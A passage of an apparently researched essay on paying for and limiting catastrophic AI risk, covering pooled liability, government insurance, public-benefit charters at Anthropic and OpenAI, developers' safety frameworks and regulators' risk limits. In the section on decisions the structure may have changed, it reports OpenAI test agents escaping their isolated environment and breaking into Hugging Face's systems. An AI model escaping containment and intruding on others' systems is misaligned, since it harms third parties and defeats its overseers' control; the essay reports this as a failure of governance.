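Insurers don't claim that any of this would replace regulation. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), Kvist says governments should play a key role in regulating the largest dangers, including AI that could help create biological weapons. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, says, "There's no substitute to government regulation." Trout acknowledges that private inspectors could discourage the government from developing its own expertise, but he also cites cases, such as airbags, in which insurers tested a safety measure and then lobbied for a law to require it.

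### The nuclear industry's three layers

The American nuclear industry already has a system for accidents that could bankrupt a single operator. Under the Price-Anderson Act, three layers of money pay for the harm:

1. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500m or so.
2. If that is not enough, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a maximum for each reactor. Together they would provide about $13bn.
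3. The operators owe nothing beyond that. The government is the third layer, though the Act leaves Congress to decide how to pay for the remaining harm.

These sums come from Trout and colleagues and are approximate. The second depends on the number of reactors and changes with inflation.

The operators contribute to the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to keep $13bn in reserve, which would cost $650m a year at the 5% assumed earlier. The system relies instead on the operators' promise to pay, which is worth only what they can pay at the time. The shared liability that Friedman proposes for AI would work in much the same way, but there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each owe $2.6bn to raise $13bn, or $20bn to raise $100bn.

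The law also concentrates responsibility for an accident on the operator, so the operator's suppliers don't have to buy separate insurance against it. This leaves insurers with more capacity to cover the operator. Trout and colleagues believe the arrangement helped the industry grow, because private insurers were willing to take on more risk once they knew the limits of their responsibility.

But the limit on liability creates another cut-off. On the first worked curve, harm above $13.5bn accounts for about $0.66bn of the $1.02bn in expected yearly losses, so a system of this size would leave almost two-thirds of the expected harm outside the industry's layers. In the $2,000bn example, a company that could owe at most $13.5bn would spend nothing on care. This counts against Trout's view that a high limit would do little harm because, beyond some point, larger possible damages don't make companies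 more careful.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage for AI losses. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the largest losses. Since the pool would not cover catastrophes, the incentive to prevent them would depend heavily on what the government charged for its layer.

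### The government as insurer

A government does not need to keep $100bn in reserve, because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster. It could sell the $100bn layer for its pure premium of $69m a year, whereas a private insurer with a full reserve would have to charge over $5bn. Taxpayers would bear a risk that investors would demand billions to take on, but taxpayers may already bear much of it without being paid. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, so they may as well charge developers in advance.

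Trout's 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government scheme for developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the disasters that private insurers could not. The government has charged nuclear operators similar fees, based on each plant's maximum power output. Such a fee encourages operators to build smaller plants but not to run them more carefully. Trout wants the fee for AI to depend on the estimated risk.

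The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster could do, and would get the probabilities by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. Suppose that on average they expect 25% of the group to say that a model has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain disaster, but 40% actually say so. Because that answer is more common than predicted, everyone who gave it earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, and the method relies on this. An expert who believes that most of the others are answering honestly can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

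Developers would still want to understate the risk, because a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout proposes making most of the experts independent and possibly ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The government would fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward people who reported them. It would spend some of the fees on safety research, giving extra money to projects that many developers had chosen to fund.

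The survey questions would determine what the fees reward. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If that were the only question, the fee would depend on size and not on care, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. To reward care, the experts would need to judge each developer's precautions, which requires access to confidential information. Developers could describe the risk without revealing their secrets, but the independent experts would have little to check those descriptions against.

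In some other government schemes, the price does not depend on how careful a company is. Trout's 2025 article gives the example of America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, so Trout would accept such a fund only alongside strict regulation. Trout and colleagues call the federal backstop for terrorism insurance a subsidy and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. The Price-Anderson system, by contrast, has brought the government a small net income.

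*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation for AI accidents could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It adds that few scholars support schemes funded entirely by the state, except where governments take part in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. Fees based on risk would partly address this objection, but only if the government could resist industry pressure to keep them low.

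The scheme could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous development. Its effect would depend on the estimated probability of extinction. If the experts' estimate were ten times too low, the fee would be too, and there would be no past claims to use in correcting it.

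## The view that a public-benefit charter can make directors count losses beyond insolvency

Extended liability and compulsory insurance both make a company pay more for the harm it risks. A charter, the company's founding document (called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware), can change what directors take into account without changing what the company owes. It does this by naming a purpose besides profit. Directors can then spend the company's money on preventing harm that the company would never have to pay for.

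The usual legal form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body that chooses some or all of its directors.

### Giving weight to harm the company cannot pay for

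In the care model, a company ignores any harm beyond its payable assets W. Suppose a charter leads the directors to give that harm a weight k, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it like the company's own loss. The company then acts as if it had this much at stake:

W + k × (L − W).

The company with $200bn could cause a $2,000bn accident, leaving $1,800bn of losses beyond insolvency. If its directors count a tenth of those losses, or $180bn, they act as if $380bn were at stake. They stop adding care when the remaining annual chance of disaster is 1/380, or 0.26%.

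| Weight on losses beyond insolvency | Amount treated as at stake | Spending on care | Remaining annual chance | Yearly cost to the company | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200bn | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $1.69bn | $10.7bn |
| A hundredth | $218bn | $0.78bn | 0.46% | $1.70bn | $10.0bn |
| A tenth | $380bn | $1.3bn | 0.26% | $1.86bn | $6.6bn |
| Half | $1,100bn | $2.4bn | 0.09% | $2.58bn | $4.2bn |
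| Full | $2,000bn | $3.0bn | 0.05% | $3.10bn | $4.0bn |

Directors who give losses beyond insolvency a weight of a tenth take the same care as they would under a rule that lets victims collect a tenth of the shortfall from shareholders. But the victims of an accident would receive $380bn under that rule, while under the charter they would still receive $200bn, because the charter doesn't move the cut-off point.

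The charter also makes directors take the size of the accident into account. If they give losses beyond insolvency a weight of a tenth, the company would reduce the chance of a $20 trillion accident to about 0.05%, compared with 0.26% for the $2 trillion accident. The charter affects poor companies' decisions the most. A company with $10bn spends nothing on care in the basic model, but with the same weight its directors would spend $0.74bn a year and roughly halve the risk.

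Giving even a small weight to outside losses can change which precautions a company buys. The earlier company with $100bn refused a $1bn-a-year shutdown system that would have limited a $2,000bn accident to $50bn, because the system would have saved its owners only $0.5bn a year in expected damages. Its directors would buy the system if they gave outside losses a weight of 3%.

Mistakes about the danger matter as much under a public-benefit charter as in the basic model. Even if directors gave full weight to losses beyond insolvency, underestimating the risk tenfold would cancel the benefit.

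Directors who count the public's losses will also count its gains. Suppose a six-month delay would prevent $2bn of expected harm, but the directors believe that an earlier release would bring the public $10bn of benefits. They would release the product even if they gave the public's losses full weight. That is the right decision if their estimates are right, but they may overestimate the benefits of their own product.

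### What Delaware requires of directors

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The statute sets no weights for these, so a board that gave outside losses a weight of a hundredth and one that gave them a half could both say they had struck a balance.

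Courts have little room to disagree with how directors balance interests. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duties owed to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty in determining whether the company may shield them from damages and legal costs, unless the company's certificate sets a stricter rule.

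Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is either 2% or $2m of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing therefore lowers the threshold from $20bn of shares to $2m, or 0.0002% of the company.

People harmed by the company cannot sue under these rules, and the statute says that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. They can still bring an ordinary claim for their injuries. A city whose hospitals lost power in a cyberattack by an AI system could try to recover its losses from the developer, but it could not sue the board for failing to weigh those losses beforehand. The investors who can bring such a case would be asking the company to spend more of their own money. Some might do so because an accident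 would reduce the value of their other investments.

At least every two years, the company must also send its shareholders a statement on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. Publication and outside certification are optional.

The statute therefore permits directors to count losses beyond insolvency but hardly compels them to. It protects a board from most lawsuits whether the board spends heavily on safety or considers the matter and spends very little, so the board's choice depends largely on who picks the directors.

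### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a securities filing from October, states that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

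The lawyers who designed the Trust explained it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a supplement to the basic public benefit form. It would start by electing one of five directors and gain a majority over time. The 2026 filing adds special votes for founders and employees:

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
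| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

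The founders hold 50.1% of the vote for every director the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic cannot dilute this vote by issuing more shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast it, it is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

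The Trust's majority on the seven-seat board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust elects three directors directly and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

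The Trust can also lose its majority through delay. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the rules before the listing, reports that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could usually break a tie.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the Trust's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace directors who ignore them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says he has seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

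The Trust's designers wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers, which they called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes this passage and raises the possibility that investors could abolish the Trust when it mattered most. In early October 2026, the agreement that governs the Trust was still private, so outsiders could not check how large a majority amending it would require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

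Because the trustees are independent, they lose no money however large the accident. In the care model, this means that insolvency does not distort their judgement as it does a shareholder's, but also that they have no financial reason to be careful. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. The four in office in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

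### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and attached conditions.

The most important condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that directors of the business must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

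This goes further than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule. In the care model, directors would have to give outside losses at least full weight, which would leave the chance of disaster at 0.05% or less. The practical effect depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. OpenAI has not published its interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by staff of two advocacy groups who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

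The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's published safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business. The conditions required that, within a year, at least one more director sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings without a vote. Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards.

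OpenAI's arrangement also gives a public official a role, which Delaware's balancing rule does not. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, here "all of humanity". California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general could therefore go to court before an accident on behalf of people OpenAI might harm, although they cannot make her act.

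Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's charitable assets would be a reliable source of compensation. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200bn. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Each holding is in the company's own shares, so a disaster that bankrupted the company would make the holding worthless just when victims needed money.

### Why supporters prefer to rely on directors

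A public-benefit charter sets no upper limit on the losses directors can consider. Shareholders can pay only as much as they own, and insurers will sell only so much cover, but directors can consider a $10 trillion loss as easily as a $10bn one. They can also count human extinction, for which nobody could collect damages. They can do this without a court ruling or insurance policy, and they can see unreleased models and test results that an insurer or regulator might struggle to obtain.

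Supporters can add that the cost to shareholders is modest. In the $2,000bn example, giving outside losses full weight in directors' decisions costs shareholders an extra $1.4bn a year, or 0.7% of the company's $200bn. If directors give those losses a tenth of full weight, the cost falls to $0.17bn a year and society still saves $4.1bn.

A charter also protects directors from pressure to take the most profitable course. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would police public debate badly, Gadinis says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public. An AI developer's board might face the same choice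 if a reckless competitor offered a very high price for the developer's models.

The founders' votes further protect Anthropic's directors. Public investors cannot outvote the founders, so they cannot replace the board for delaying a profitable product. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trustees' lack of a financial interest as a way to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* similarly argues that the company's structure helps its mission and commercial success advance together.

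Investors have been willing to fund such companies. Mowshowitz puts the total that Anthropic has raised at $141bn. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. Companies can evidently raise capital even when shareholders' votes are weak. But investors might have paid so much because they don't expect the charter to cost them anything.

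### Market pressure and powers that others can take back

Critics doubt that directors will keep giving weight to outsiders once doing so becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit conflicts with profit. She asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their models' safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost any question. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask how to measure it.

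Competition matters even if directors are sincere. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will take the other steps in a set of proposals called Pacing the Frontier only if the whole industry does. A charter gives directors no control over competitors. Giving the public's losses more weight might even lead directors to speed up if they fear a less careful rival.

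OpenAI's history shows that a board with legal authority can still lose to employees and investors. In November 2023 the nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether directors would act on losses beyond insolvency. But a board that wanted to stop a profitable release could face the same revolt. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees and founders can overrule the Trust by voting, so employees would not need to revolt.

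The foundation's hold on OpenAI could also weaken without anyone breaking the rules. Its powers last only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. It must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or mission, but the agreement doesn't give the attorney general an explicit veto. Because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, largely the same people would be on both sides of the decision. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final conditions offer more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

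Directors need staff as well as authority to supervise a company. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the business, although the foundation has hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. If they rely mainly on the managers they supervise to report a danger, they may never get to weigh it.

### Decisions that the structure may have changed

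In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Some evidence against this came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted.

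These delays are the best public evidence that such a structure has changed a decision, but Kolter did not explain in that testimony how serious the dangers were or what the delays cost. If nobody resisted the delays, management might have waited even without the committee. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, a year before OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, so the delays are evidence for a nonprofit committee with power over releases and only weak evidence for Delaware's balancing duty. No comparable decision by Anthropic's Trust appears to be public.

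A serious failure followed in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its tests three days later.

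It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about any of this beforehand. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. The attack happened during testing, so the committee could not have prevented it by halting a release. It might have prevented the attack through its wider authority over model development, but only if someone had told it about the earlier warnings.

Better records would show whether these structures constrain anyone's decisions. For each delay, OpenAI could publish what management had recommended, why the committee disagreed and roughly how much revenue the company lost. A delay that management had opposed and that lost the company a lot of revenue would be strong evidence of constraint, especially if a competitor without such a committee had released a similar model. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used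 its powers, what staff it has and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

The view would gain support if Anthropic's Trust replaced a director over the founders' objections and the new board then gave up a profitable release. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery". A court ruling that a board had failed to balance its duties would also support the view. Such a case is easier to bring now that Anthropic is listed, because shareholders with $2m of its stock can sue.

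Comparing ordinary companies with public benefit corporations would be less informative, because founders who already care about the public are more likely to choose the form. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by following companies that switched, such as the software developer Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021 after eight years as a listed company. But the listed public benefit corporations that preceded Anthropic are much smaller, and those that sell glasses, insurance or office software make few decisions that could lead to trillion-dollar accidents.

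If the Trust never removes a director, outsiders will find it hard to know why. Managers may be avoiding dangerous decisions because they expect the Trust to object, or the trustees may have concluded that they would lose if they tried to remove one.

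## AI developers' stated risk tolerance and the case for public limits

A public-benefit charter lets directors consider losses beyond insolvency, but it doesn't specify how much risk to accept. The largest AI developers come closer to specifying this in their published safety frameworks. To put a point on a risk tolerance curve, a company has to name a size of loss and the highest annual probability of that loss it will accept. It also has to decide whose losses to count and who can approve the risk.

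### Harm to society on paper

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. By the estimate cited earlier, the pandemic cost the United States alone $16,000bn, which is 80 times what a company with $200bn could pay. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

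The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It also covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

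Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) lists capabilities that could lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". It describes what a model could do, such as give substantial help with a major cyberattack, but doesn't specify how many deaths or how large a financial loss would count as "severe".

| Developer | Whose losses | Size of loss | Acceptable probability | Who decides |
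|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world's | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | None given | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Society's | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None given | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Society's | "Severe", with no figure | None given | Internal governance bodies |

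All three developers plot society's losses on the horizontal axis, so in theory the cut-off point doesn't apply. A $10 trillion accident counts as worse than a $1 trillion one, even though either would bankrupt most companies.

### The same disasters in a securities filing

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes many of the same dangers as risks to investors. The risk section makes up about 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The section treats catastrophes and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. The company also warns that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

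Companies write prospectuses to tell investors what they could lose, so the focus on investors' losses is not evidence that Anthropic ignores everyone else. But an investor has no reason to distinguish between two accidents that would both make the shares worthless.

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the costs to other people. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks, based on court cases, investigations and news reports. The register could help with harms that have already occurred, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm flagging innocent people, but it would be less useful for estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

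### The missing probability

The frameworks don't state an acceptable probability, so nobody can draw a tolerance curve from them. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for meeting this standard, but a critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was still unclear how much assurance would be enough. A company could use the same words whether it accepted a 1-in-100 chance of severe harm or only 1 in a million.

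Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It explains that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to specify in advance which tests would show that a model is dangerous or which precautions would make it safe.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) describes as quantifying the risk from its models. The headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) state the conclusions in words. According to one, the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims their developer did not intend) that Anthropic has failed to notice. According to another, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with such misalignment.

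Readers could interpret these phrases very differently. One might take them to mean 1% and 60%, and another 0.1% and 80%. If a misaligned model would always attempt a catastrophe, the first reader would put the chance of a successful attempt at 0.4% and the second at 0.02%. For a $2,000bn accident, the expected harm would be $8bn for the first reader and $0.4bn for the second.

The developers are more precise about capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore had to apply stronger safeguards before releasing it.

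A capability threshold can change what a company does even if nobody has agreed on a probability. But a developer that sets its own threshold can also move it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework as Astra approached the Critical level. New monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs, which suggests what a stricter standard can cost.

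### Who accepts the risk

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the company's leaders, and the board committee described earlier can halt a release. The public has no vote in either company's decision.

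Anthropic's board and Trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company adds little danger because other developers' models already pose it. Suppose five developers sell models that could each help terrorists build a weapon, and the annual chance of an attack is 1% as long as at least one model is available. Each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would leave the chance at 1%. If all five accept that argument, nobody withdraws a model and the risk remains.

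According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

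Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it wants third parties to decide whether every frontier developer's safety case is good enough. That proposal would take the final decision away from the company, but it does not specify an acceptable probability either.

### An estimate is not a limit

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about AI systems that build more capable successors. A constant annual risk of about 1% would add up to 10% over a decade.

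Hubinger was estimating the danger from the whole industry, not stating how much danger Anthropic would accept. His decision to work there also does not show how much he would accept himself. If he thought the risk was 10% with Anthropic in the race and 11% without it, he could believe that his work reduced the risk and still find both figures unacceptable.

Anthropic's chief executive has not given a limit either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Such rules could greatly reduce the risk without specifying how small it must be.

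### Why set rules before an accident

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares liability, which makes companies pay after accidents, with safety rules imposed beforehand. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which favours liability. Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer, since courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors also have to check companies that never cause harm.

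Rules set in advance work better than liability when a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit, and both could be true of a large AI disaster. Shavell concludes that society should often use rules and liability together.

In the earlier example, a company with $200bn would choose to spend $0.69bn a year on preventing a $2,000bn accident. If a regulator required it to spend $3.0bn, the amount that is best for society, the company's assets would no longer determine how careful it was. But the extra spending would exceed the company's savings in expected damages by about $1.4bn a year, so the expected penalty for disobeying would have to be larger than that. A regulator can collect the penalty while the company is still solvent.

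SB 53, California's frontier AI law, sets a maximum penalty of $1m per violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100bn, the maximum fine would be $3bn, enough to make the $3.0bn rule worth obeying if the regulator caught at least about half of the violations.

The regulator might also require the wrong amount of care. The annual chance of disaster without care is really 1%, and the table shows what would happen if the regulator misjudged it.

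| Regulator's estimate | Required spending on care | Actual remaining chance | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $10.7bn |
| 1% | $3.0bn | 0.05% | $4.0bn |
| 10% | $5.3bn | 0.005% | $5.4bn |

In the example, underestimating the danger tenfold costs society $6.7bn a year more than estimating it correctly, while overestimating it tenfold costs $1.4bn more. This difference favours strictness when the regulator is unsure, but the example omits any benefits that a strict rule would delay. Discovering a drug a year late, for instance, could cost society more than the extra care does.

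### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Regulators in other industries have set limits based on deaths, regardless of what the company could pay. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its annual probability is above 1 in 5,000. This limit is one point on a tolerance curve for society's losses.

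We can extend this point into a line by assuming that the acceptable probability of an accident is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The highest acceptable probability of N or more deaths would then be 0.01/N. Some regulators have required the probability to fall faster. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites, for example, divided the acceptable probability by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. The extensions below are illustrative, and Britain did not adopt them as limits for AI.

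| Deaths in one accident | British point, probability falls in proportion | British point, probability falls with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The slope is a choice about how much worse society considers one large disaster than many small ones. With the proportional line, a thousand accidents that each kill 50 people count the same as one that kills 50,000. People who think a very large disaster could cause lasting damage to society have a reason to prefer the steeper line. OpenAI already specifies a harm of thousands of deaths, so it could set a tolerance point by adding a probability.

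The US Army Corps of Engineers uses dam software that plots estimated risk and a tolerable limit on the same graph. In one Corps example, a structure has an 8.8 in a million chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill about 132 additional people on average. That is 0.0012 expected deaths a year, slightly above the limit of 0.001. The structure would exceed the limit even if its owner could compensate all 132 families.

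### The Federal Reserve's method for large banks

Since 2015, the US Federal Reserve has used a relative limit to set extra capital requirements for the largest banks. It starts with a large bank whose failure would not threaten the whole financial system. It then asks how much less likely a more important bank's failure must be for the expected harm to the economy to stay the same:

chance of failure × harm from failure = the same product for the reference bank.

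The Federal Reserve aims to set large banks' capital requirements so that a bank whose failure would do twice as much harm as a reference bank's is half as likely to fail. It scores harm by such things as a bank's size and its connections to other institutions, and it uses large banks' past losses to estimate how far extra capital reduces the chance of failure. If each additional 1.5 percentage points of capital halved that chance, a bank whose failure would do eight times as much harm as the reference bank's would need 4.5 points more.

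The earlier model of care leads to the same rule. The best probability for society is 1 in 2,000 for an accident that would cost $2,000bn and 1 in 4,000 for one that would cost $4,000bn. If returns to care diminish faster than in that model, doubling the loss cuts the best probability by less than half.

A regulator could apply the method to AI by comparing the worst accidents that different developers might cause, without putting an exact price on each one. If one developer's worst accident would be ten times as harmful as another's, it would need to be a tenth as likely. The regulator would still have to choose a reference developer whose risk the public accepts. It would also need to know how much each safeguard reduces the risk, but AI has no equivalent of the decades of bank losses that could be used to estimate this.

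### What the law calls a catastrophe

Three American states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks by August 2026, according to *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

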